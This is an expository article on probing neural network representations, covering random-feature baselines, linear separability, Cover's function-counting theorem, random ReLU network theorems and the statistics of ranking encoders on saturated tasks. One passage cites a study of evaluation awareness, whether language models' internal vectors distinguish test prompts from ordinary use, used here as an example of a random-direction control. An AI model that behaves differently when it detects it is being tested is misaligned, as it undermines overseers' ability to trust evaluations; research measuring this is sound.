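# Probing tasks that are too easy to rank representations: random-feature baselines and linear separability

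## Probes, linear separability and random-feature baselines

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal vectors contain. A researcher freezes a trained network's weights, records the vectors it computes for a set of inputs, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from those vectors. A high score on new inputs indicates that the label is easy to extract from the vectors. Researchers also use probe scores to compare networks, treating a higher score as evidence of a better representation. This comparison is unreliable on some tasks because a network with random weights scores about as well as a trained one.

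An *encoder* is a model, or the part of a model up to a chosen layer, that turns an input into a vector. That vector is the input's *representation*, and it stays fixed during probing. A *probe* is a small supervised classifier or regression model that predicts a chosen label from representations. Probes are linear unless stated otherwise. For each possible label, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, and it predicts the label with the largest sum.

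Perhaps the earliest probing work dates from 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties (Belinkov, 2022, *Probing Classifiers*). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trained linear classifiers on the layers of deep image classifiers and named them probes. It compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. The probes are linear because an image classifier's last layer is linear, so a probe at an earlier layer measures how far the network has already brought its input into a form the last layer could use. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the probe's error on photographs fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block, almost never rising along the way.

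### How a probing comparison works

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated newspaper text, uses 45 such tags. To compare two encoders on this task, a researcher runs both over the same sentences and stores one vector per word from each. The researcher then trains one probe per encoder, with the same form, training sentences and settings, and scores both probes on sentences held out from training. Since only the vectors differ, the researcher attributes any difference in score to them.

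Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran this comparison on ELMo, a 2018 language model that passes word vectors through two recurrent layers. With almost 40,000 training sentences, a linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly from the first layer, 96.6 percent from the second, and 96.3 percent from an untrained recurrent network of the same kind running on ELMo's word vectors. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better than the second, but the untrained network came within one percentage point of both.

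Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) compared many more encoders in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, using ten probing tasks to test three types of sentence encoder trained in eight ways. They also included untrained networks, which beat many of the trained ones on several tasks, including identifying which words a sentence contains.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, states the hypothesis that a probing experiment can test. The hypothesis is that the representation has features that predict the property, that a specific family of functions, such as linear ones, can use those features, and that the probe finds them with a specific training method and dataset. The result must also hold on new examples, and the score must be better than that of a baseline representation. A near-tie with an untrained network calls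 the last condition into question.

### Linear separability and margin

Two classes are *linearly separable* if there is a hyperplane with every example of one class on one side and every example of the other class on the other. A hyperplane is the set of points x for which w·x + b = 0, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. In two dimensions, it is a straight line. For example, if words are plotted as dots on a sheet of paper, with nouns in blue and verbs in red, the two classes are linearly separable if a straight line can divide the blue dots from the red ones. One red dot in the middle of the blue ones is enough to prevent this.

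The *margin* is the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest example x, given by |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Two encoders may both separate nouns from verbs, one with a wide margin and the other with a very narrow one. Accuracy on those words is 100 percent in both cases, so it does not reflect the difference.

Separability of the training examples is a much weaker result than accuracy on new ones. *RAPTOR* (2026), which studies probes with few training examples, looked for linear classifiers with no training error across 28 layers and six text datasets, and found one in 152 of 168 combinations. The search did not always converge, so a failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. With enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate even arbitrarily labelled points, regardless of what the encoder learned. Alain and Bengio warned in 2016 that a probe with too many features would overfit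 and that its measurements would then be meaningless.

Probing comparisons therefore report held-out accuracy, the share of new examples that the probe labels correctly. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) define a label as linearly represented at a given layer of a model, over a given distribution of inputs, if some weights W and constants b keep the expected loss at or below a tolerance ε. If the loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, the expected loss is one minus the accuracy. ELMo's first layer, at 97.2 percent accuracy, would satisfy the definition for any tolerance above roughly 0.028. Training a probe yields only one choice of W and b, so its accuracy can be lower than that of the best hyperplane.

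Strictly, a set of points is either linearly separable or not, and a probe can score 97.2 percent on held-out data whether or not its training set is separable. Much current work doesn't distinguish separability from accuracy. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026), for instance, treats a rise in held-out accuracy as an increase in linear separability. Alain and Bengio also used the term this way, as convenient shorthand for a matter of degree.

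### What to compare a probe score with

Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score alone is not enough to tell. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, reports a consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Four controls are in common use, and they differ in which part of the experiment they replace.

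| Control | Encoder | Labels | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | real | none |
| Shuffled labels | trained | random | trained |
| Random probe direction | trained | real | random, not trained |
| Random-feature baseline | random weights | real | trained |

Uniform guessing is the easiest baseline to beat. With 45 tags, it is right about 2 percent of the time, far below a probe's score of 97 percent, but most tags can be predicted from the word alone. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can score well by mapping the word "walk" to "verb" without detecting its role in the sentence. A more demanding baseline is a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that such a table was 71.6 percent accurate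 on supertagging, a much finer-grained task with 1,327 tags that encode how a word combines with its neighbours.

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher keeps the trained encoder, randomly reassigns the labels among the examples and retrains the probe. Held-out accuracy should drop to chance. If it does not, something is wrong with the evaluation, such as overlap between training and test examples. The control checks the probe and the data split but does not show whether the encoder's training mattered. In Hewitt and Liang's variant, called a control task, each word keeps one random tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed by memorising words.

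A random probe direction is a different control from random features, though the two are easy to confuse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies whether the vectors of language models distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. As a control, it takes a random direction in each layer of six models and measures how far each input's vector points along it. This measure separated the two kinds of prompt no better than chance, scoring near 0.5 at every layer on a scale where 1 is perfect. The control uses a trained encoder and an arbitrary direction, whereas a random-feature baseline uses an arbitrary encoder and a probe with thousands of weights to fit to the labels. Chance scores for random directions are therefore no evidence that a probe on an untrained network would also score at chance.

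The *random-feature baseline* is the score of the same probe on features from an encoder with random, untrained weights. High baselines date back to the earliest work on linear probing. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and found that its random layers cut the test error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Most of the gain came at the first nonlinearity, the step that sets negative values to zero.

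In 2018, Zhang and Bowman made the comparison under more controlled conditions, varying the training objective while holding the architecture and the source of the training text constant. They also tested an untrained copy of the network. Their probe was nonlinear, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The best trained encoder, a bidirectional language model, scored only 3 percentage points higher than the untrained copy on part-of-speech tagging and 8 points higher on supertagging. When they cut the probe's training data to 1 percent, the untrained copy fell below the lookup table on both tasks. The untrained copy's high score had depended on plentiful labelled examples, which fits their explanation that the probe was memorising configurations of words.

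Later work on a newer type of model supports this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probed BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, and 100 copies with randomly redrawn weights for parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers scored reliably above the random copies. The other layers do carry part-of-speech information, but much of it is already available in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe's score with guessing does not separate this inherited information from what the trained network has computed. Researchers disagree about how much of a network to randomise, and so how much inherited information to leave in the baseline.

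### Ceiling, headroom and saturated tasks

A probe's score should also be compared with the *ceiling*, the highest score that the task and its labels allow. The ceiling may be below 100 percent because annotators make mistakes and some cases are ambiguous. Belinkov notes that researchers estimate it from human performance, the best published result, or a model trained directly on the task without frozen representations. *Headroom* is the difference between the ceiling and the random-feature baseline.

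In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, trained layers can improve on the untrained network's score of 96.3 by at most 3.7 points, and the two trained layers are only 0.6 points apart. The ranking also changes with the probe. When the probe has one hidden layer, the first layer of ELMo scores 97.3, the untrained network 97.1 and the second layer 97.0, so one trained layer scores below the untrained network. The three differ more on the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. There the simplest probe scores 79.9 on the untrained network, 84.5 on the second layer and 89.7 on the first.

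A *saturated task* is a probing task on which encoders, including random ones, score so close together that their ranking is not reproducible. This can happen in two ways.

When every encoder scores near the ceiling, as in part-of-speech tagging, the encoders may differ a great deal in how they represent the label without differing much in accuracy. This can happen even when the random-feature baseline is low. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) probed successive training checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. Each probe had to tell a Python construct, such as a real "for" loop, from the same word in another role, for instance inside a comment. On the untrained network, the median accuracy over 164 constructs was 0.653, and with shuffled labels it was 0.50. It was already 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens of text, and 0.999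 after 2 trillion tokens. The probes distinguish trained from untrained networks very well, but they cannot rank the trained checkpoints. Ample room above the random-feature baseline is therefore necessary for a ranking but does not guarantee one.

In the other case, trained encoders do no better than random ones, although all of them score well below the ceiling. Suppose that three trained encoders score 71, 72 and 73 percent, random networks score between 70 and 74, and people score 95. The encoders could score much higher, but training has not moved them outside the range that random weights produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar overlap for the sentiment of film reviews. With 1,000 sentences, every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random copies. Anyone who had compared BERT only with guessing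 would have credited its training with a result that random weights could also produce. Training may still have made a difference, since the later layers were further from the random copies and a larger sample might have confirmed that trend.

Researchers have proposed four ways to decide which of several trained encoders has the better representation when the probing task is saturated. The first is to keep the task and score each encoder by its gain over a random network, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the quantity of interest. The second is to keep the task but measure more than accuracy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for example, adds a measure of fragility for cases where accuracy has levelled off. The third is to use harder tasks, on which trained and random encoders differ more in accuracy, as they did in Zhang and Bowman's supertagging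 experiment. The fourth and most sceptical is to stop ranking encoders by probe accuracy. It draws on *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), in which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues treat a probe as an estimate of information and argue that a powerful enough probe can recover any property the input determines.

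## Why random features can separate the classes

Untrained networks do well on probing tasks for two unrelated reasons. They can score perfectly on a small training set because a hyperplane in several hundred dimensions can separate almost any labelling of a few hundred points. High dimension alone does not explain a high score on new sentences, which requires the random layers to preserve information about the input that predicts the label. In text, this information is often the identity of the word.

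### Counting separable labellings

Take N points in D dimensions and give each of them one of two labels, which can happen in 2^N ways. Most authors credit the count of how many of these labellings a hyperplane can separate to a 1965 article by Thomas Cover. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved it in a report for the US Air Force and traced the argument to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli. For hyperplanes through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

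C(N, D) = 2 × [binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, D−1)],

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points must be in *general position*, which means that any D of them are linearly independent: none is a weighted sum of the others. Beyond that, their arrangement makes no difference to the count.

A probe also has a constant b, so its hyperplane doesn't have to pass through the origin. Giving every point an extra coordinate equal to 1 turns b into one more weight. D in the formula is therefore 3 for points in a plane and 769 for 768-dimensional vectors.

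For the four corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the formula gives C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a straight line can separate the two classes in 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are XOR ("exclusive or"), which labels a corner 1 when exactly one of its coordinates is 1, and the same labelling with the classes swapped. No line can separate the classes in these two because the centre of the square would have to be on both sides of it. The centre is halfway between (0,1) and (1,0), which are in one class, and also halfway between (0,0) and (1,1), which are in the other.

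The formula comes from adding points one at a time. Suppose a hyperplane separates some labelling of N points, and we add another point. At least one of the two labels for the new point keeps the labelling separable. Both do if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a slight tilt can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N, D−1) labellings allow both labels, and C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1). In the square, lines can separate all 8 labellings of the first three corners. Six of these allow both labels for the fourth corner, so lines can separate 8 + 6 = 14 labellings of all four corners.

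When N is no larger than D, the sum includes every binomial coefficient for N−1, and these add up to 2^(N−1). Doubling this gives 2^N, so every labelling is separable. When N = 2D, the sum includes the first half of the coefficients, which by symmetry add up to half the total, so half of all labellings are separable. Cover called 2D the separating capacity. The fraction of separable labellings equals the chance of getting at most D−1 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin, so in high dimensions it drops steeply around N = 2D.

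The standard version of BERT has 768-dimensional vectors. If they are in general position, a linear probe can fit any binary labels on up to 769 training examples, even labels assigned by coin toss. With 1,400 examples, it can still fit more than 99.9 percent of all possible labellings. It can fit exactly half of them with 1,538 examples and fewer than one in 10,000 with 1,700. These figures hold whether or not the encoder has been trained.

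However, real vectors may not be in general position. If they all lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem still applies there with the dimension of the subspace in place of D, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that general position usually fails for data with low-dimensional structure, and they bound the count for any set of points. The upper bound is C(N, r), where r is the number of dimensions the points span. The lower bound is C(N, s), where s is the largest number such that any s of the points are linearly independent. If BERT's vectors for some dataset spanned only 100 dimensions, a probe could fit at most half of all labellings of 200 examples, whereas the full dimension suggests it could fit half of all labellings of 1,538 examples. A single repeated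 vector lowers s to 1, and the lower bound then guarantees only the two labellings that put every point in the same class. A repeated vector does rule out some labellings, because no hyperplane can separate two identical vectors with different labels.

### What one nonlinear feature adds

One extra feature makes XOR linearly separable. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and add h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) as a third coordinate. This feature is 1 at the corner (1,1) and 0 at the other three, so it lifts one corner of the square out of the plane. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2h − ½ is then positive for one class and negative for the other.

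| Corner | XOR label | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | −½ |

The margin of this hyperplane is ½/√6, or about 0.20. The same h also works for labellings other than XOR. Counting the constant, each point now has four coordinates and the points are linearly independent, so N = D = 4 and all 16 labellings are separable.

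The feature does not need careful design either. The unit ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) switches on at the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. If that line crosses the square's interior and is not parallel to a side, the unit makes all 16 labellings separable. Randomly drawn weights therefore work as soon as one unit's line crosses the square.

A linear feature would not have helped. Adding x₁ + x₂ as the third coordinate tilts the square in space but leaves it flat, and its diagonals still cross. More generally, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) leaves linear separability unchanged if it never sends two points to the same place. Any gain from a random layer must therefore come from its nonlinearity. This agrees with Alain and Bengio's untrained digit classifier, in which most of the improvement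 came at the first ReLU.

Cover's count also applies to nonlinear features. For any fixed list of D features, a linear classifier can separate C(N, D) labellings if the feature vectors are in general position. Each extra random feature therefore adds capacity for two more training examples.

### Random features and kernels

When we count labellings, we treat them all as equally likely, but real labels usually vary smoothly with the input. Kernel methods use this smoothness. A *kernel* is a function κ(x, x′) that gives the similarity of two inputs. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and it can learn curved boundaries in the input space. Large datasets require a lot of computation because the number of similarities becomes very large.

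In 2007, Rahimi and Recht proposed random features as a faster substitute for computing a kernel exactly. Each feature is √2 cos(w·x + b), where w is a random vector and b is a random shift between 0 and 2π. The product of this feature for two inputs x and x′ is cos(w·(x − x′)) plus a term that averages to zero over b. If the entries of w come from a normal distribution, the average product over many draws approaches the Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly as the two inputs move apart. A linear classifier on enough of these features therefore behaves much like a kernel machine, even though the features are not learned. Similarly, as an untrained network gets wider, suitably scaled inner products between the vectors it produces approach a fixed kernel that depends on the architecture.

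Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply this to probing. Let z(x) be the quantities that a probe is meant to recover, such as the positions of objects in an image. Their Proposition 1 assumes a bounded, continuous kernel whose function space contains every coordinate of z. That space consists of weighted sums of similarities to particular inputs, together with the limits of such sums. The proposition also assumes random features f whose inner products approach the kernel as their number grows. Then, for any error ε and any failure probability above zero, there is a number of features beyond which some linear readout W satisfies

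E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε,

except with that probability. With enough random features, in other words, a linear map can read out any target in the kernel's function space as accurately as one likes.

The expectation is taken over the whole distribution of inputs, so the proposition covers new inputs, which Cover's count does not. But the proposition only establishes that a good readout exists, and a probe trained on a limited number of labelled examples might not find it. It also does not give the number of features required. Kutluozen and colleagues regard it as an empirical question whether the effect already dominates at the 100 to 1,000 dimensions of typical encoders, and they test this in a simulation and on vision models.

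### How wide a random network has to be

Other theorems do give explicit widths, for the stricter goal of putting every point of each class on the correct side. In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) considered two classes inside a ball of radius 1, with points of different classes at least a distance δ apart. The classes could otherwise be intertwined in any way. A random network with two ReLU layers, normally distributed weights and biases drawn uniformly from an interval makes these classes linearly separable with high probability if both layers are wide enough.

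For finite classes, the required width of the first layer grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, but also with the eighth power of 1/δ, where δ is the gap between the classes. A gap of 0.1 contributes a factor of 100 million. The second layer's width grows as a power of the number of points, and the exponent rises as the gap narrows. The guaranteed margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the second layer's width. Dirksen and colleagues expect that the dependence on the gap can be improved, because earlier work showed that a network can fit arbitrary labels with a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of points.

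Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) showed in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that one random layer is enough to make two bounded classes linearly separable if there is a gap between them. In their proof, they sort the points by distance from the origin, farthest first. For each point, they look for a unit that is active there and inactive at every later point of the opposite class. The ReLU unit in the XOR example is one such unit, since it is active at (1,1) and zero at both points of the other class. They then choose the readout weights one by one so that each point ends up on the correct side. Extra units don't prevent separation, because the readout can give them a weight of zero.

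A random unit does this job for a given point with probability at least p, so enough random draws will supply a suitable unit for every point. For N points and an allowed failure probability η, a width of log(N/η)/p is sufficient. The difficulty is that p can be extremely small. For d-dimensional inputs in a ball of radius R, with weight vectors of length 1 and constants between −R and R, it is

p = (δ²/8R²)^d / (8(d − 1)).

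For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, with a ball of radius 1, a gap of 1 between the classes and a failure probability of 1 percent, the sufficient width is about 900 billion units. The guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of points, and here it is below 10^−2000. In a second theorem, Ghosal and colleagues replace the input dimension with a quantity based on *Gaussian width*, which measures how far a set extends in a typical random direction. For data that occupy few directions, the sufficient width then no longer grows exponentially with input dimension, but it still grows exponentially with the square of the Gaussian width.

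*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) extends the theory to classes that stretch to infinity. Each class must be a finite union of closed convex regions, with a positive gap between any two regions of opposite classes. The cone generated by the differences between two such regions, including its boundary, must also not contain a complete straight line. Under these conditions, two random ReLU layers separate the classes with a positive margin, with high probability. The widths sufficient for this grow at most linearly with the number of dimensions that the differences span, if the other geometric quantities stay fixed. However, these widths can grow exponentially with those other quantities, which include the number of regions and the ratio of their distance from the origin to the gap.

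Two of Liu and Yang's examples show why these conditions matter. The first is a three-dimensional version of XOR, defined on the eight regions where every coordinate is at least 1 or at most −1. The class depends on whether the product of the coordinates is positive. A network with one hidden ReLU layer cannot separate these classes at any width, but a network with two can. The second example has three parallel strips that are infinitely long in one direction, with the middle strip in one class and the outer two in the other. The gap between the classes is ½, but random networks of any finite depth and width fail with probability 1, because a line between two such strips has to run exactly parallel to them and a random line does so with probability 0.

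Finite datasets avoid both obstacles because they are bounded. They also need far less width than these theorems suggest. By Cover's count, 1,000 random features, rather than the 900 billion in the example above, are enough for any labelling of 1,000 points if the feature vectors are in general position. The larger number comes with a guaranteed margin, and versions of the theorems cover whole regions of the input space as well as finite samples. For an encoder with 768 or 1,024 dimensions, the theorems show that random layers can make classes linearly separable in principle, but they do not predict a score.

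### Labels that depend mostly on the word

In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, the untrained network scored 96.3 percent on new sentences, which Cover's count cannot explain. The almost 40,000 training sentences contain hundreds of thousands of words, far more than twice the dimension of any encoder they compared. A linear probe could not have fitted that many words if they had been given random binary labels.

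The calculation changes if we count distinct words instead of occurrences. Suppose that an encoder gives each word the same vector wherever it occurs, and that each word has one usual tag. A thousand occurrences of "the" are then a single point, and use no more of the probe's capacity than one would. With 1,024 dimensions and a constant, a probe could assign any tags to 1,025 distinct words, provided that their vectors are in general position. A few thousand common words make up most of the running text in a newspaper. Words with similar trained vectors also tend to have similar tags, so the same weights can tag many words correctly, including some that never appeared in the probe's training data. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network had this advantage because its input was ELMo's trained word vectors.

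Random features can separate the classes only if the random layers keep different words distinct. Each unit in a random layer measures the input along a random direction, and many such measurements together preserve most of the information about where the input lies. Liu and Yang prove a version of this for their first layer. Under their conditions, the distance between two points of opposite classes grows by at most half and shrinks by at most a fixed factor. Their theorem does not cover recurrent networks or transformers, which mix information from neighbouring words into each vector. In a transformer, however, each layer adds its output to its input, so a copy of the original word vector passes through even when the layer's weights are random.

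This explanation fits several earlier results. The untrained networks of Conneau and colleagues were good at identifying which words a sentence contains, and Zhang and Bowman tested the idea directly with a word-identity task. The explanation also suggests that an untrained encoder should fall behind a trained one when labels depend on context. For example, "walk" can be a noun or a verb depending on the rest of the sentence, so a probe can't reliably tag it from the word alone. Supertags depend on the surrounding words much more often than parts of speech do, which fits the trained encoder's larger advantage on them in Zhang and Bowman's experiment.

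New sentences consist largely of words from the probe's training data, so word identity helps the probe classify them, whereas high dimension alone does not. A random encoder can therefore score well on held-out examples without overfitting or any leak between training and test sets.

### From the training set to new examples

Cover also found that separating the training set often does not determine how a new example will be classified. A new point is ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training set puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. In the square, 6 of the 8 labellings of three corners leave the fourth ambiguous. In high dimensions, if all separable labellings are equally likely, a new point is almost certain to be ambiguous until there are more than two training examples per dimension. With four examples per dimension, a third of new points are still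 ambiguous. Real data are more favourable, as Cover acknowledged, because examples of the same class tend to cluster and training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the classes.

A wide margin also helps a probe classify new examples, and Dirksen and colleagues point out that standard results use the margin to bound the error on those examples. These bounds weaken as the margin shrinks relative to the size of the vectors. The random-network theorems usually guarantee margins too small to give a useful bound for a probe with a realistic training set.

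Ghosal and colleagues cite a result for kernel ridge regression, a standard kernel method, in which n examples and roughly √n log n random features are enough for an error bound of order 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, √n log n is about 920, which is close to the width of real encoders. But the constants in the bound also matter. They depend on the target and the kernel, and nobody has worked them out for parts of speech and an untrained transformer. The practical way to find out how well random features do on a particular probing task is to train a probe on them.

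*RAPTOR* tested representations from trained models for linear separability and found a hyperplane that separated the training examples for 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. It trained linear support vector machines, which look for a wide-margin hyperplane, with three very high penalties for errors, and counted a layer as separable if any of them made no mistakes. The perceptron, an older algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake, succeeded on 144 of the 168. Such results are unsurprising when the number of dimensions is close to or above the number of examples, as it often is in this kind of probing. The test used the real labels, so it would have to be repeated with shuffled labels to show how much of the separability was due to dimension alone.

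On a dataset called Common, 24 of the 28 layers had separable training sets. *RAPTOR*'s probes, averaged over layers, were only 69 to 74 percent accurate on new examples across six language models. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, fewer layers were separable (22 of 28), yet accuracy on new examples was higher than on Common for all six models.

Separable training data also make the result depend more on how the researcher trains the probe. Logistic regression, the usual method, has no finite solution in this case, because scaling up the w and b of a separating hyperplane always lowers the training loss. A penalty on large weights restores a finite solution, and its strength affects which of the many separating hyperplanes the probe ends up near. *RAPTOR* compared a penalty tuned on validation data with a fixed one, using the same vectors and labels. Tuning raised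 accuracy on new examples by 3.5 percentage points on average.

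## Why differences on a saturated task do not rank encoders

*RAPTOR* gained 3.5 points by tuning its probes, which is about four times the gap between ELMo's first layer and an untrained network on part-of-speech tagging. A small gap between two encoders can therefore have causes other than their quality, such as probe tuning, and these causes matter more as a task saturates.

### The parts of a probe score

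An encoder's observed accuracy is the sum of five terms:

accuracy = q + b + e + p + t.

The quality q is the average accuracy that encoders trained in the same way would reach on an unlimited supply of test items if the probing set-up neither helped nor hindered them. The bias b is the advantage or handicap that the set-up gives this encoder, for instance because its vectors are wide. The term e depends on the random seed used to train the encoder, and p depends on the seed used to train the probe. The test-sample error t arises because any finite test set is a little easier or harder for the encoder than the whole population of items.

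A researcher wants the difference in q between two encoders but observes the difference between two sums. (If the question is about one released model and not the method that produced it, e counts as part of the model's quality.)

Headroom limits how far apart the qualities can be. Suppose that the ceiling is 100 percent and that two encoders cover 80 and 90 percent of the headroom. With a random-feature baseline of 60 they score 92 and 96, a gap of 4 points. With a baseline of 96 they score 99.2 and 99.6, a gap of 0.4. Test-sample error also shrinks near 100 percent, but more slowly than the gap. If each encoder has its own 2,000 test items, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.75 to 0.24 points, so the ratio of the gap to its standard error, z, drops from 5.3 to 1.6. By convention a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, a threshold that equally good encoders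 exceed by chance in 5 percent of comparisons, counting both directions. Only the first gap is significant, although the encoders cover the same shares of the headroom in both cases. The terms b, e and p may also shrink near the ceiling, but they need not shrink in proportion to the headroom.

When trained and random encoders overlap well below the ceiling, their qualities are close for a reason other than the ceiling, and test-sample error is larger than it is near the ceiling. At 72 percent accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two scores, each from a separate sample of 2,000, is 1.4 points. Scores of 71, 72 and 73 percent are therefore compatible with three equally good encoders.

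### An example with 2,000 test items

Suppose that encoder A scores 97.0 percent and encoder B 97.4 percent on 2,000 test items, which means 60 errors against 52. For separate test samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.970 × 0.030/2000 + 0.974 × 0.026/2000) ≈ 0.0052,

or about 0.5 points. The gap is 0.4 points, so z is below 1.

Both encoders saw the same items, however, and a paired comparison uses this. Suppose that 30 items defeat both encoders, 30 defeat only A and 22 defeat only B. Only the last two groups bear on which encoder is better. The paired standard error is √(30 + 22)/2000, or 0.36 points, and

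z = (30 − 22)/√(30 + 22) ≈ 1.1.

Two equally good encoders would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Squaring this z gives the statistic of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors wherever two models answer the same questions, though they do not always help much. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of language models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score. Here the standard error is 0.38 points for a single score of 97.0 and 0.36 points for the paired difference.

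How many items would settle the matter? A test has 80 percent power if it detects a real difference four times out of five. If the true gap is 0.4 points and the encoders keep disagreeing on 2.6 percent of items, this takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.026/0.004² ≈ 12,700 items.

A gap half as large, at the same rate of disagreement, would take about 51,000 items. These figures assume that items are independent, but words from the same sentence are related. A tagging test therefore needs more words, and its standard error should be clustered by sentence.

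Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured statistical power on real probing tasks. In one comparison, they tested BERT against a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The two differed by roughly 9 to 15 points on detecting swapped words, and 256 test items were enough for 80 percent power. BERT and GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, mostly differed by 3 to 5 points on predicting a sentence's tense, and there 1,024 items were too few but 4,096 were enough. This increase is roughly consistent with the required number of items growing with the inverse square of the gap.

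Zhu and colleagues also proposed using a small pilot study to plan the size of a dataset, but their own results show that this can be very unreliable when the gap is small. For BERT and GloVe, the recommended number of training examples ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million, because the measured gap ranged from 4.9 points down to 0.9. If the two set-ups are equally good, no amount of data will separate them, and the recommendation is meaningless. Zhu and colleagues call such a comparison "collapsed". In their example, they compared a linear probe with a small nonlinear one on BERT's vectors and could not tell the two probes apart with about 16,400 test items.

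Comparing more encoders makes it more likely that one will lead by chance. If ten equally good encoders have a true accuracy of 97 percent and each is scored on its own sample of 2,000 items, the best and worst will differ by about 1.2 points on average, or about 0.8 points on a shared test set with the disagreement rate of the example. Ten encoders also form 45 pairs, and about two of these will look significant at the 5 percent level by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, corrects for all pairs so that researchers cannot test only the promising ones. It also cites a 2020 finding that NLP test sets of standard size are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

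### Variation between seeds

Error bars computed from a test set don't include variation between random seeds, while repeated runs on the same test set don't measure the error that comes from sampling the test questions. Wang gives an example of this sampling error in which two models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

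Random seeds alone can produce differences that researchers treat as progress. In 2021, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* trained image classifiers from the same pretrained weights with 50 different seeds. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, varied by about half a percentage point, a difference many in the field would have considered publishable. These runs updated the whole network, so their results could vary more than those of a linear probe. A linear probe trained to convergence with a penalty on its weights has a single solution, so changing the seed does not change the result.

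Retraining the encoder takes a lot of compute, and many comparisons skip it. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) compared training losses for image encoders. For each loss, it trained four encoders from different seeds and five probes on each, then averaged the five probe scores to get one score per encoder. The 20 probe scores are not independent, because each group of five shares an encoder. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between encoders and 0.1 between probes on the same encoder. The overall mean then has a standard error of √(0.3²/4 + 0.1²/20), or about 0.15 points. Treating the 20 scores as independent would give 0.07, and adding more probes per encoder would barely reduce the true standard error.

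Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, separated these sources of variation for a closely related problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns a language model's vector into a longer one with few nonzero entries. Sparse probing scores it with a probe that may use only k of those entries. Chanin first ran the same evaluation five times on one autoencoder. With k = 1, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so two single runs must differ by 3.5 points to count as reliably different. A newer version of the benchmark, with 113 datasets instead of 5 and a penalty tuned by cross-validation, brought this down to 0.4 points.

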